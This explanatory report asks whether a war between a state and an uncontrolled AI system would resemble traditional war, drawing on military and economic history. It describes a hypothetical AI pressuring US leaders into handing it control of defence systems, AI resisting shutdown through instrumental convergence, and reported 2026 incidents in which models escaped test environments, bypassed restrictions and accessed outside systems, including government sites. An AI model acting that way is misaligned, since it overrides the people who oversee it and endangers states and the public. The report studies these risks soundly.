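# Would Wars Between Nations and Advanced AI Systems Be Fought Like Traditional Wars?

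## What a war between a state and an AI system would be

A war between a state and an artificial intelligence (AI) system would be a conflict in which a government and its armed forces fight one or more AI systems that act on their own, with no human in charge. No such war has happened, but strategists, philosophers, economists and lawyers have written about the possibility because AI systems have quickly become more capable and nobody yet has a reliable way to control what a very capable one would try to do.

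These writers disagree about how much the fighting would resemble past wars. Some expect factories, energy and supply to decide the outcome, as in the large wars of the twentieth century. Others think AI would change what makes an army strong, or that the people attacked might not recognise the conflict as a war. Judging between these views is hard without knowing who would be fighting, what counts as a war, and what makes a war "traditional".

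### Who would be fighting whom

Most discussion of AI and war is about states using AI as a tool to fight each other. Armies use software to pick out targets, steer drones or break into networks, but human governments on both sides start the war, bear its losses and decide when to stop.

*Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, argues that aggressors often attack because a new technology has convinced them that they will win quickly. In 1914, Germany trusted its railways and arms industry to beat France before Russia could mobilise. The United States expected precision weapons to make Iraq easy in 2003, and Vladimir Putin may have expected Ukraine in 2022 to fall almost as easily as Crimea had in 2014. A lead in AI could tempt a government into the same error, especially if it seemed to offer a way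 to kill or cut off the enemy's leaders at the outset. The examples are mostly failures, and the commentary acknowledges that quick victories do sometimes happen. The history is therefore good evidence that leaders misjudge new weapons, but weaker evidence of what AI weapons could do.

This report is about war between a state and an AI adversary, which is an AI system or group of systems that no human controls and that uses force against a state to pursue its own goals. A drone swarm that one government launches at another is not an AI adversary, however little supervision it has in flight, because it serves that government's goals.

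In mixed cases, an AI system has human allies or acts through a state. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) sketches a case set in 2030, in which an American AI system presses the country's leaders for access to all their defence systems, insisting that only it can stop its Chinese counterpart, and ends up in total control of them. The United States would formally be the belligerent, though no American would be making the decisions. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein imagines AI systems inside existing states with fewer rights than people have, so that their relationship with people resembles that of two ethnic groups in one country. A war between them would be a civil war, perhaps a guerrilla one. If the AI side won in a weak state, it might set up a state of its own, and later wars with it would be wars between states.

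An AI system backed by a country would also have that country's land, factories and soldiers, so a war against it could look quite traditional from the outside.

Nobody has fought an AI adversary, so most of the evidence has to come from wars between states. These wars are good evidence on some questions, such as how well AI-guided weapons perform against an enemy who adapts, or how fast an army uses up its munitions. They are much poorer evidence about what an AI system would fight for or what would make it stop, because people have decided both on every side of every war so far.

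### What kind of AI system could be an adversary

Goldstein's paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work humans can do, across most fields. Some leading AI companies have made building it their stated mission. Goldstein considers only AGI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically (predict what others will do and plan around it), and have roughly human-level power.

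The goals could conflict partly because of how developers make AI systems. Developers train a modern system by rewarding some behaviour over other behaviour, so it picks up its goals indirectly instead of having them written in line by line. The reward may fail to capture what the developers meant, or a goal that worked in training may produce quite different behaviour once the system is in use.

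An AI system with nearly any goal will usually achieve it better with more resources, more power and more freedom of action, a pattern that AI researchers call instrumental convergence. Even a system with a harmless goal would have a reason to hold on to its electricity and chips, and to resist anyone who tried to switch it off. This is a reason to expect clashes of interest between states and AI systems, but most clashes of interest never end in war. Goldstein spends most of his paper on the separate question of whether the two sides could strike a bargain.

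The condition about power limits the inquiry to the wide range of cases in which each side can seriously hurt the other. An AI system much weaker than people poses little threat to a state, and catching it would be a job for the police or a company's security staff. Goldstein compares a vastly stronger system to a person stepping on an ant-hill. Such a system would lose almost nothing in the conflict, so it would not need strategy. Military history will be less useful to someone who expects AI to pass through the range between these extremes in a few months than to someone who expects it to take decades.

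Within the band, the adversary could be one very capable system acting alone, a swarm of identical copies, or a corporation or government made up of different AI systems under some agreement. Goldstein argues that AI systems could gradually build a government, in reply to the objection that without one they could hardly coordinate well enough to threaten a state. AI workers might begin with strikes at the companies that use them, then pool money for shared research, make decisions by online poll, pay for forces to protect one another, and finally levy taxes backed by the threat of force. Very large AI-run corporations could also come to resemble a government. He adds that a war would not require a government, because loosely organised guerrillas can disrupt a state too.

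This sequence is speculative, and human governments could see most of its early steps and intervene before that became difficult. Copies of a single model might be able to skip much of the sequence if they really shared the same goals.

### What counts as a war

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz gave the best-known definition of war in *On War* (1832): "an act of force to compel our enemy to do our will". Goldstein uses the word more loosely, for any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict fought to achieve a goal.

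The two definitions agree on most cases but differ on some that matter here. Clausewitz requires an enemy whose will the force is meant to bend or break, while Goldstein requires scale and duration. Suppose an AI system released a lethal virus in an attack that ended within a week and was not meant to get anything from the survivors. The attack would be violent and serve a goal, but it would not be a means of compelling anyone and would not be sustained, so it would be doubtful whether to call it a war on either definition. Data theft by an AI system would clearly meet neither definition.

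Military thinkers also distinguish between war's nature and its character. Its nature, which they take to be the same in every age, is violence for a political purpose between opponents who react to each other amid chance and confusion. Its character is everything that changes with the times, including weapons, organisation, tactics and speed. On this view, war's character changed greatly between the fifteenth century, when archers decided battles, and the twentieth, when artillery did, but its nature stayed the same.

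The Brookings commentary relies on the same idea when it warns that an edge in AI will not make victory quick, because quick victory is not usually in the nature of war. Most military theorists who write about AI treat it as one more new weapon, which changes war's "character" but not its nature, although Zweibelson doubts that the distinction would still hold after AGI arrived. The classical account fits an AI adversary awkwardly in one respect, because it assumes a political purpose and it is not obvious that an AI system would have politics. Goldstein's definition avoids this problem because it requires only a goal.

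### Five features of traditional war

The wars between industrial states in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries are the natural model of traditional war. They had five features that a war with an AI adversary might or might not share.

- The parties are identifiable and hold territory. A French soldier in 1914 knew which country he was fighting, where its capital lay and which border its army had crossed. AI systems, as Goldstein points out, may have no territory, no cities and no civilians.
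- A mobilised economy supplies the forces. Governments turn car plants over to tanks and aircraft engines, ration fuel and food, and move workers into munitions. An army that outruns its supplies soon stops being able to fight.
- Each side uses violence to compel the other. Killing and destruction are a means of making the enemy's government give way, or of leaving it unable to refuse.
- The war ends by settlement or surrender. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and an armistice stopped the fighting in Korea in 1953. Either kind of ending needs someone on each side who can agree to terms and get the troops to obey them.
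- Rules limit whom the fighters may attack. International humanitarian law, the body of law on how armies may fight and whom they must spare, protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded. Armies have often broken it, but it depends on being able to tell a soldier from a civilian.

Many real wars lack one or more of these features. Goldstein notes that civil wars now account for most wars and most casualties, and the rebels in a civil war may hold no fixed territory and have no arms industry. Some wars fade out without anyone signing an agreement. So a conflict with an AI adversary could lack a feature and still be a recognisable kind of war, as a guerrilla campaign is. Its resemblance to a traditional war would be a matter of degree, and would depend on which features were missing. Having nobody on the other side who could agree to end the war would be much stranger than having no front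 line, which is already familiar.

### The nearest events so far

In 2026 several AI systems did things on real computer networks that their developers had not intended. Two episodes from the autumn drew particular attention.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October by the AI company Anthropic, describes how its model Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some cases involved sites run by American government agencies. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

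The other was at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September. The model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred.

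An incident in July came closer to an attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI models exploited an unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment and then breached Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open-source AI. Anthropic reviewed its own records and eventually found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to hacking tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

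At least one reported target belonged to a state. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that, according to the AI evaluator Transluce, agents apparently from OpenAI tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this at the time of the report. The department found no evidence of any effect on its site or databases.

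These incidents were far from war, because there was no violence and no sign that any of the systems was trying to make a government give way. In Anthropic's four cases, Claude was carrying out a hacking exercise set by its testers, against targets that turned out to be real, which is poor evidence of a goal it would fight for. The developers also kept control, since they could cut a connection or halt a training run, whereas an AI adversary is by definition a system that no human controls. The incidents do show that AI systems can already break into real computers when nobody meant them to, and that barriers built to contain them sometimes fail. These failures were not rare. BNN Bloomberg reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

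## The case that economic conditions decide wars

None of the AI systems in these incidents owned a factory or a weapon. According to one old view of war, an armed force can be no stronger than the economy that equips and feeds it, so these systems would have been weak opponents however good they were at breaking into networks. Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, gave a well-known early statement of this view in the 1870s, and economic historians have since checked parts of it against the records of the two world wars.

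### Three claims about economics and war

The claim that economic conditions decide wars can mean that they decide who wins, how armies fight, or whether a war breaks out. Someone can hold one of these claims without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

Economists have mostly argued about who wins wars. Raymond Goldsmith, who had helped manage the American war economy, wrote in 1946 that the Allies won the Second World War because they could make far more munitions than the Axis powers. Broadberry and Harrison (2008), in *Economics of the World Wars*, defend a more qualified version, in which a country's wealth per head matters as well as its size. The historian Paul Kennedy similarly argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which covers five centuries of great-power rivalry, that a country's military standing tends to follow its share of the world's production,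 often after a delay. The political scientist Michael Beckley has tested whether richer countries also fight better in individual battles.

Engels, in *Anti-Dühring* (1877), was more interested in how armies fight. He thought that weapons, organisation, tactics and strategy, and therefore victory and defeat, depend on how far production and transport have developed. He also held a version of the claim about why conflicts start, arguing in an earlier chapter that force is only a means to economic advantage.

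Broadberry and Harrison give some modern support for that last idea. World trade broke down in the 1930s, and the economies of Germany, Italy and Japan were too small to prosper without food, fuel and materials from abroad, so their governments tried to secure these by conquest. According to power transition theory, a more general theory from political science, war becomes likely once a rising state has roughly 80 per cent of the leading state's power. *Deficiency of Disparity* points out that the theory can give contradictory predictions depending on whether one measures power by gross domestic product (GDP) or by a composite index, and ignores the political and military details of particular conflicts.

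This is the weakest of the three claims. Britain, France and the Netherlands faced the same collapse of trade as Germany and responded by trading more with their existing colonies. Economic conditions can explain why a government wanted something without explaining why it attacked someone to get it. The same would be true of an AI system that needed electricity and chips. The claims about who wins and how armies fight have much better evidence and matter more for what a war with an AI adversary would be like.

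### Engels's argument

*Anti-Dühring* attacks Eugen Dühring, a Berlin philosopher with a following among German socialists. Dühring held that political force is the fundamental thing in history and that economic conditions follow from it. He took his example from *Robinson Crusoe*. Crusoe, sword in hand, makes Friday his slave, so their economic relationship begins with violence.

Engels first argues that Crusoe enslaved Friday for his labour. To use that labour, Crusoe needed tools and materials for Friday to work with, and enough food to keep him alive. So somebody must already have produced a surplus before anyone could benefit from enslaving another person.

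He then asks where Crusoe got the sword. If Crusoe could find a sword on his island, Friday might equally well turn up one morning with a loaded revolver and make Crusoe do the work. He argues that force requires weapons and that better weapons usually beat worse ones, so the side that can produce better weapons has the advantage. That ability depends on production as a whole, since weapons and other goods rely on the same mines, workshops and skills. An army also costs money, which a state can only get from an economy that has already produced it.

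Engels supports this with a history of European warfare. When gunpowder reached Western Europe in the fourteenth century, making powder and guns took the industry and money of the town burghers. Kings allied with the towns could now knock down the nobility's castles, and bullets could pierce knights' armour. Engels considers the introduction of firearms "a step forward in industry" and the political change a result of it.

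The infantry changed more slowly. It took over three hundred years to develop a musket good enough to arm every foot soldier. Early eighteenth-century soldiers were mercenaries, many pressed into service, who would desert if their officers gave them the chance. Commanders therefore drew them up in a long line three ranks deep. The line could advance only on flat ground, at about 75 paces a minute, and could not change formation once the fighting began.

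In the American War of Independence, these lines met rebels who could not drill but could shoot, and who fired in loose groups from the cover of woods. The lines could not counter this skirmishing. The armies of the French Revolution were large and badly trained, but they had to defend Paris, so they could not just disperse into the woods. They attacked in columns, which were easier to keep in order and moved at a hundred paces a minute or more, with skirmishers out in front. Engels adds that this way of fighting depended on two technical conditions: the French had lighter carriages for their field guns, and in 1777 they had copied the slanted butt of the hunting rifle, which let a soldier aim at one man with some hope of hitting him.

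By 1870 the French and the Prussians both had breech-loading rifles, which a soldier could load far faster, but they still fought in close formations much like those of the flintlock period. At St. Privat on 18 August, the Prussian Guard attacked in company columns, which were smaller than the traditional battalion columns. The five regiments most heavily engaged lost 176 officers and 5,114 men in less than two hours. Engels's *Infantry Tactics, Derived from Material Causes. 1700-1870*, a longer draft of the chapter first published in 1935, gives the strength of those regiments as 15,000, so they lost more than a third of their troops. For the rest of the war German infantry fought as skirmishers, which soldiers under fire had already been doing against orders.

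Engels's last example is the warship. In the Crimean War of the 1850s, the main warships were wooden and relied mostly on sails. Twenty years later they were armoured steamers of 8,000 to 9,000 tons, with steam engines that steered the ship, turned the gun turrets and loaded the guns. He called such a ship "a floating factory" and observed that the engineer had become more important than the captain. Only a few places could make one. Britain built all of Turkey's armoured ships, nearly all of Russia's and most of Germany's, and hardly anyone outside Sheffield made usable armour plate.

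Engels counts technology as part of production, so his view allows that weapons matter. He would agree that better rifles won battles, and add that an economy had to be able to make them. A war won by a superior weapon therefore counts against his view only if the weapon came from something other than the general state of industry.

### Where Engels went wrong

Engels also predicted in these pages that no further advance in weapons could revolutionise land warfare. He argued that guns could already hit a battalion as far off as anyone could see it, and that a soldier could load a rifle faster than he could aim it. Within forty years the machine gun had helped to produce the trench deadlock of the First World War, and tanks and aircraft then helped to break it.

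The mistake is odd because it contradicts his own theory. If weapons follow industry, and industry keeps advancing, there is no reason for weapons to stop. He recognised this in naval warfare, where he described a race between armour and guns so fast that a ship was often out of date before its launch. He did better in 1887, when he forecast a European war of three or four years with eight to ten million soldiers. The length was about right, although the number of men who eventually served was several times larger. His record suggests that someone who uses an economic theory of war to think about AI could get the scale of a future conflict roughly right and still badly misjudge the weapons.

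Engels also treats so much as economic that it is hard to think of a battle that would count against him. He includes the weapons, the roads and factories, and even the soldiers. In his account, the Americans could skirmish because they were hunters, and they hunted for economic reasons. The French had a mass army because their Revolution had freed the peasants economically.

A fairer test is whether new technology came before the changes in warfare that Engels describes. Howard and Guilmartin (1994) take up this question in separate essays in *Two Historians in Technology and War*. Michael Howard, one of the best-known British military historians, thought that the fundamental changes in warfare before the nineteenth century had social and political causes. In his account, the soldiers who defeated the knights of Western Europe in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries used pikes and bows,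 which had existed for a long time, but the English and the Swiss were newly willing to put peasants at the centre of their armies. He also attributed Napoleon's campaigns to the French Revolution rather than to any technical breakthrough.

Howard agrees with Engels about the period after that. Industry gave armies weapons with much greater range and accuracy, and railways and the telegraph let governments move and supply as many men as the population and economy could support. Generals came to manage attrition, aiming to exhaust the enemy's society until it could no longer fight. In the Second World War, bombers attacked the factories and their workers directly. Howard still thinks the nature of war stayed the same throughout. His account suggests that Engels's claim about how armies fight is mostly true of the industrial age and doubtful before it, but it leaves open whether the claim would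 hold for later wars.

The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck argues that Engels moved away from the simple version. In New Left Review's *Technology, Warfare and the Growth of the State*, Streeck reads Engels's later military writing as the beginnings of a second theory, in which the means of destruction develop alongside the means of production and affect them, but economic development does not determine how the means of destruction develop. States gain most from this development because only they can afford modern weapons and the armies to use them. States then compete over these weapons for reasons that have little to do with trade or profit.

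Weapons can also influence industry. Samuel Colt delivered 130,000 revolvers to the Northern states in the American Civil War, and Streeck suggests that mass production from standard parts may have begun with Colt. Later, American arms programmes contributed a great deal to air travel, nuclear energy and microelectronics.

Streeck acknowledges that he is filling in a theory Engels only sketched, but nuclear weapons make it hard to dismiss. North Korea is poor and has a small economy, yet its bombs give much richer states a strong reason not to invade. If some weapons can do far more damage than the size of the industry behind them would suggest, estimates based on industrial capacity will sometimes be wrong about who is dangerous.

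### Production in the two world wars

The best evidence that economies decide who wins wars comes from *Why the Rich Won*, by the economic historian Mark Harrison (2004), which compares what each side fielded in both world wars.

| | Allies | Central Powers or Axis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First World War** | | | |
| Soldiers mobilised | 41.0 million | 25.6 million | 1.6 |
| Field and heavy guns | 59,900 | 82,400 | 0.7 |
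| Machine guns | 656,000 | 319,000 | 2.1 |
| Aircraft | 124,500 | 47,300 | 2.6 |
| Tanks | 8,919 | 100 | 89 |
| **Second World War** | | | |
| Years served by soldiers | 106.4 million | 76.9 million | 1.4 |
| Combat aircraft | 370,000 | 144,000 | 2.6 |
| Guns | 1,357,000 | 462,000 | 2.9 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 216,000 | 51,000 | 4.3 |
| Major naval vessels | 8,999 | 1,734 | 5.2 |

In both world wars, the Allied lead was generally larger in equipment than in men. The Allies also had the larger economies once the United States joined them. Excluding colonies, the combined GDP of Britain and France in 1938 was only 70 per cent of that of Germany, Austria, Italy and Japan. By 1942 the main Allies were Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, whose combined 1938 GDP was about twice that of the main Axis powers.

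Harrison then asks why some countries produced more during the two wars and others less. Across twenty countries, prewar GDP per head accounts for about three fifths of the differences. He found little effect from war plans and preparations, and concludes that the best way to prepare was to be large and prosperous beforehand.

Wealth per head matters because a poor country needs most of its output to keep its people alive. In 1913 Britain's colonies, not counting dominions such as Canada, had eight times Britain's population but roughly the same total income. Britain could use little of that income to fight Germany, because the colonies were far away, their income was hard to tax, and most of it went on subsistence.

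Food was the biggest difficulty for poor countries in the First World War. Russia, with its millions of farmers, ran short while Britain did not, the opposite of what observers had expected. Broadberry and Harrison explain why. Britain paid its farmers more, and they grew more. In Russia, the army took young men and horses from the farms, and the factories switched to weapons. Peasants could then buy little with the money they earned from grain, so they ate the grain instead of selling it. The government gave what food it could get to the soldiers, and the cities went hungry. The Russian economy was much weaker for war purposes than its size suggested, because the government could not get hold of a large part of it.

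The Soviet Union was the great exception in the Second World War. Although it was relatively poor in 1941, its command economy let it shift resources into the war faster than any other country in the comparison. It could not spare an unusually large share of its people for the army, but it gave its soldiers far more weapons than expected for a country with its income.

Harrison puts two limits on his argument. Rich countries needed time to turn their wealth into armies, and distance from the fighting slowed them further. All the aggressors had planned for wars short enough to end before the enemy's greater resources mattered. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, accepts that until late 1941 or early 1942 Germany and Japan defeated economically stronger opponents through surprise, speed and better generalship. Economics decided the war only after the Axis had failed to win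 quickly. If Germany had won the Battle of Moscow in 1941, the production figures would look like a much weaker explanation of the outcome.

The historian Richard Overy objects that production totals leave out moral, political, technical and organisational factors. Harrison replies that these factors mattered but tended to even out over a long war. Armies that were losing usually learned and held together, and collapses of morale, such as Russia's in 1917 or France's in 1940, were rare. An army with plenty of supplies could also survive bad decisions. The Allies recovered from the disaster at Gallipoli in the First World War, but the Axis lacked the resources to recover from its defeat at Stalingrad in the Second.

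This is a good answer for the two world wars, but two wars are a very small sample, and the United States was on the winning side in both. And the three-fifths figure measures how much countries produced, not whether they won.

A country with a large total output can still lack a material its weapons need, and the materials that matter change with technology. John Guilmartin, in the essay printed with Howard's, argues that coal and iron largely determined military strength in 1914, and that oil had replaced them by 1939. Germany had so little fuel that its army still used horses to pull much of its artillery. German engineers had also designed light, very powerful anti-tank guns, but had to give them up in 1942 because the ammunition needed tungsten and the country had none to spare.

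### Do richer countries also fight better?

Harrison's argument is mostly about quantity. Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, asks whether soldiers from richer countries also do better man for man. His main data come from an American military collection covering 381 battles since 1900. For each battle he divides the attacker's casualties by the defender's and compares the result with the two countries' GDP per head.

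The richer side did better. Beckley found the same result when he measured development by energy use or steel production instead, and when he used a separate dataset on whole wars. Earlier researchers had found that democracies and countries with better-educated people fight more effectively. Once Beckley accounted for wealth, education no longer made a clear difference and democracies did somewhat worse.

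Beckley thinks wealth helps countries win wars by giving them better equipment and more skilled troops. A country that makes good civilian machinery can also make good tanks, keep them running and afford to let crews practise in them. In the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks could destroy Iraq's Soviet-designed T-72s from up to 3,700 metres away, while T-72 rounds fired from within 500 metres often failed to damage an American tank. Spending alone did not give Italy good equipment. In the mid-1930s it spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States. But it had only 2.8 per cent of the world's manufacturing in 1938, according to figures Beckley takes from Kennedy, and it entered the Second World War with 3.5-ton tanks armed with two machine guns.

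Even with wealth included, Beckley's full model explains a little under half of the variation in casualty ratios. One political factor also mattered in his test: armies from countries with more recent coups did worse than their wealth would predict. The two world wars and the Arab-Israeli wars make up a large part of the battles in his data, although he tried to correct for this.

### Richer sides that lost

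The materially weaker side has won about half of all modern wars. The United States was much richer than North Vietnam, won most of the large battles and killed far more soldiers than it lost, but it withdrew its forces in 1973, and the North took Saigon two years later. The Soviet Union left Afghanistan in 1989 after nearly ten years of fighting. The United States and its allies later spent almost twenty years there, and the Taliban were back in Kabul before the last American troops left in August 2021.

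Beckley replies that governments rarely fight wars that both sides expect to go the same way, because the weaker side would usually give in first. The wars that do happen are therefore disproportionately ones in which the weaker side makes up for its poverty by caring more about the outcome. The logic seems right to me, but it's a large concession.

Wealth decides how much damage a state can do, but does not determine how much loss either side will accept before it stops fighting.

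Howard drew a similar lesson from Vietnam and from the American intervention in Somalia in the early 1990s. Western societies had learned to kill on an enormous scale from a safe distance, but they could still lose to well-led opponents who were more willing to die.

Stephen Biddle raises a different difficulty in *Military Power* (2004). He argues that how an army uses its troops and weapons, which he calls force employment, often matters more than how many it has or how good they are. Modern weapons kill troops who move in the open in large groups. Armies that survive use what Biddle calls the modern system, in which small units spread out, stay under cover, move independently and fire to pin the enemy down while others advance, and commanders hold reserves in depth behind them. He found that the standard measures of military strength predicted winners no better than coin flips.

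St. Privat fits Biddle's argument at least as well as Engels's. The Prussian Guard had the same rifles before and after the battle, but its soldiers changed how they moved under fire. Industry had made the old formation suicidal, but the generals still had to find an alternative, and more than five thousand men fell before they accepted one.

Beckley objects that Biddle tested the economic view unfairly by comparing each side's total resources with casualty ratios, which measure how well soldiers fight one for one. A large, poor country may lose ten men for every one it kills and still win, because it has more than ten times as many. Measures of wealth per head do much better on the same kind of data. The two positions overlap, since richer countries can more easily afford the training that Biddle's tactics require, but some rich armies have not chosen that training or have done it badly.

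### What follows for an AI adversary

If the economic view is right, an AI adversary would be about as strong as the economy it could command. Its skill at planning or hacking would count for little in a long war unless it could also keep producing weapons and replacing its losses. It would need the material basis of war, meaning the people, energy, factories, raw materials and transport that produce and supply armed force. Engels's question about Crusoe's sword applies here, because someone would have to make the AI system's drones and the chips it ran on. Even a very clever AI adversary would face Italy's problems if its share of world manufacturing were as small as Italy's was in 1938.

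Economic resources help a side in a war only if it can command them. Russia's government could not get grain from its own peasants in 1917, and an AI system might likewise run the software in thousands of factories without controlling them in a war, because engineers could walk out or cut the power. An AI adversary with a state on its side, or with factories that needed no human workers, would be in a much stronger position.

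An AI adversary might also get more military power out of a given economy than a state could. Beckley's *The Power of Nations* argues that gross measures such as GDP and population are misleading because they don't subtract a country's liabilities from its assets. A state has to feed and house its people before it can spend on war. An AI adversary without a population would avoid that expense, although it would still have to power its computers and look after any humans whose work it needed.

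The evidence against the economic view suggests where this prediction could fail. An AI adversary might win before the state could mobilize its larger economy, as Germany nearly did in 1941, or it might use its forces much better than human commanders do. Nobody knows how much loss it would accept. It might also obtain a weapon whose destructive power depended little on the size of the economy behind it. Without one of these advantages, a system that relied on factories and power stations under human control would probably lose a long war against a large industrial state. Its chances would improve as it gained control of more of the economy, and would depend heavily on how fast AI could make that economy grow.

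## The case that AI changes what military power is made of

Every economy in the world wars ran on human labour. A government that wanted more soldiers or shells had to find more people or take them from other work, as Russia took them from its farms in the First World War. Some writers think AI could end this dependence. If machines could do the work of soldiers and factory workers, a state could manufacture its labour, and its strength would depend on its chips, power stations and factories instead of its population. The same would be true of an AI adversary, which has no population.

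### From people to machines

People have served armed forces as soldiers, workers and taxpayers. *The future of war is the future of society*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, recounts how guns made large armies of ordinary men possible. A farmer could learn to use a gun in a couple of weeks, whereas a mounted archer in 1400 had trained all his life. By the 1600s the largest armies had grown from tens of thousands of men to hundreds of thousands. Governments needed better tax collection and more borrowing to pay for them, and the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that the modern state grew out of the bureaucracies that raised this money.

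The blog's author, who admits he is no military expert, expects drones to reverse the first part of this history. Soldiers get more expensive as a country gets richer, because they could earn more elsewhere and the public values their lives more. Machines tend to get cheaper. He thinks human infantry will cost too much to be worth using once drones can fly and fight without a pilot. One possible result is a static front where a country can win only by producing more drones than its enemy.

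Population would still matter if machines replaced only soldiers. People would still have to build the drones, mine the copper and keep the electricity running, and their wages would still supply much of the tax revenue. The argument also requires robots to do most of this work. A government could then get its revenue from the output of machines and expand its workforce much faster than any country has by raising children, who take nearly twenty years to become workers or soldiers.

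Most of the uncertainty is in that further step.

### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how automated factories and robots might build more of themselves, leading to a period of very fast growth. Davidson and Hadshar wrote the paper for the research organisation Forethought and call it a "rough research note". They divide the process into three stages.

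In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch them, advise them in real time and reorganise the factory around what it learned. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, as a one-time gain. They multiply three rough guesses: workers could become twice as productive, firms could become three times as productive, and the number of manual workers might double as AI took over office jobs. The first two guesses come from studies of how much more productive the best workers and firms are than the average today. Multiplying all three assumes that the gains don't overlap and that twice as many workers would have enough machines and materials.

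Robots replace the workers in the second stage. A large group of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they could produce more of everything in the group, including the robots. No single robot would need to be able to copy itself. Each round of building would enlarge the workforce for the next.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines do the building. Small things can be faster to build, just as bacteria multiply faster than animals. This is the most speculative stage, and a war could end long before anyone reached it.

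Davidson and Hadshar expect physical growth to start later than the growth in AI ability and to go more slowly. AI can learn office work from existing documents and recordings, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Robots also seem to improve more slowly. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, while the efficiency of robots may take one to four years to double. A company can also run millions of copies of a capable AI system almost as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design. So for some years an AI adversary might plan better than any general but still need people to build its weapons.

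The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. To gauge the speed of the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how long a doubling would take if AI ran the factories but physical technology stayed as it is.

- American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note prints billions, evidently by mistake.) If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
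- An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work. At a cost of about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of new factories raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour in design and management brings it back to about one.

These are very simple calculations. The manufacturing figure leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that factories rely on, which would also have to grow. Davidson and Hadshar accept that one slow-growing type of equipment could hold back everything else, but they doubt that raw materials would, because economies have usually found substitutes. The estimates are also not entirely consistent, since the main text gives around a year for the first doublings and the supporting appendix ends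 with "a few years".

They expect growth to speed up after that, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Judging by cost records from other industries, the number of robots might double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Eventually a doubling might take only days or weeks. That estimate comes from the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats, which show that something complicated can copy itself that fast but are weak evidence about whether an economy could.

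### Two economies that start equal

How much this matters militarily depends on how fast output doubles. Suppose two countries have economies of the same size. One doubles its physical output every 25 years, a growth rate of about 2.8 per cent a year. The other has automated its factories and doubles its output every year.

After five years, the automated economy has doubled five times, to 32 times its original size, while the other economy has grown by 15 per cent. The ratio between them is about 28 to 1. After ten years, the automated economy is 1,024 times its original size, the other has grown by 32 per cent, and the ratio is about 776 to 1.

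The main Allies of 1942 had about twice the prewar GDP of the main Axis powers, an advantage the automated economy would have after one year.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time and on the assumption that the whole economy grows at the new rate. The table varies these one at a time, while the rival's economy always doubles every 25 years.

| What grows quickly | Ratio after 5 years | Ratio after 10 years |
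|---|---|---|
| The whole economy doubles every year | 28 | 776 |
| The whole economy doubles every 2 years | 4.9 | 24 |
| The whole economy doubles every 6 years, as the robot stock recently did | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| An automated sector, at first 1 per cent of the economy, doubles every year | 1.3 | 8.8 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, since automated factories would start as a small part of any economy. In that case, hardly anything would seem to have changed after five years, but after ten the country would have almost nine times its rival's output.

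The figure of 776 also depends on several other assumptions that matter at least as much. The fast-growing economy must not run short of electricity or some essential part, and its government must be able to turn the output into weapons. The rival must also fail to copy the technology, buy it or bomb the factories, even though it would have years to see what was coming. The figure is therefore best treated as an illustration of compound growth. But a country could win a war with a much smaller advantage. Even an economy that doubled every two years would have almost five times its rival's output after five years.

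### What robots could do in late 2026

None of this can begin until robots can do most physical work. In the autumn of 2026 they were still far from that but improving quickly.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks how well robot-control systems do on standard sets of tasks. The share of tasks the best system could complete at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 per cent over the next three months. General-purpose language models held the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots.

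Tests on real robots gave similar results. The robotics company XDOF had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra control a two-armed robot through 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent for the model OpenAI had released two months earlier. Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

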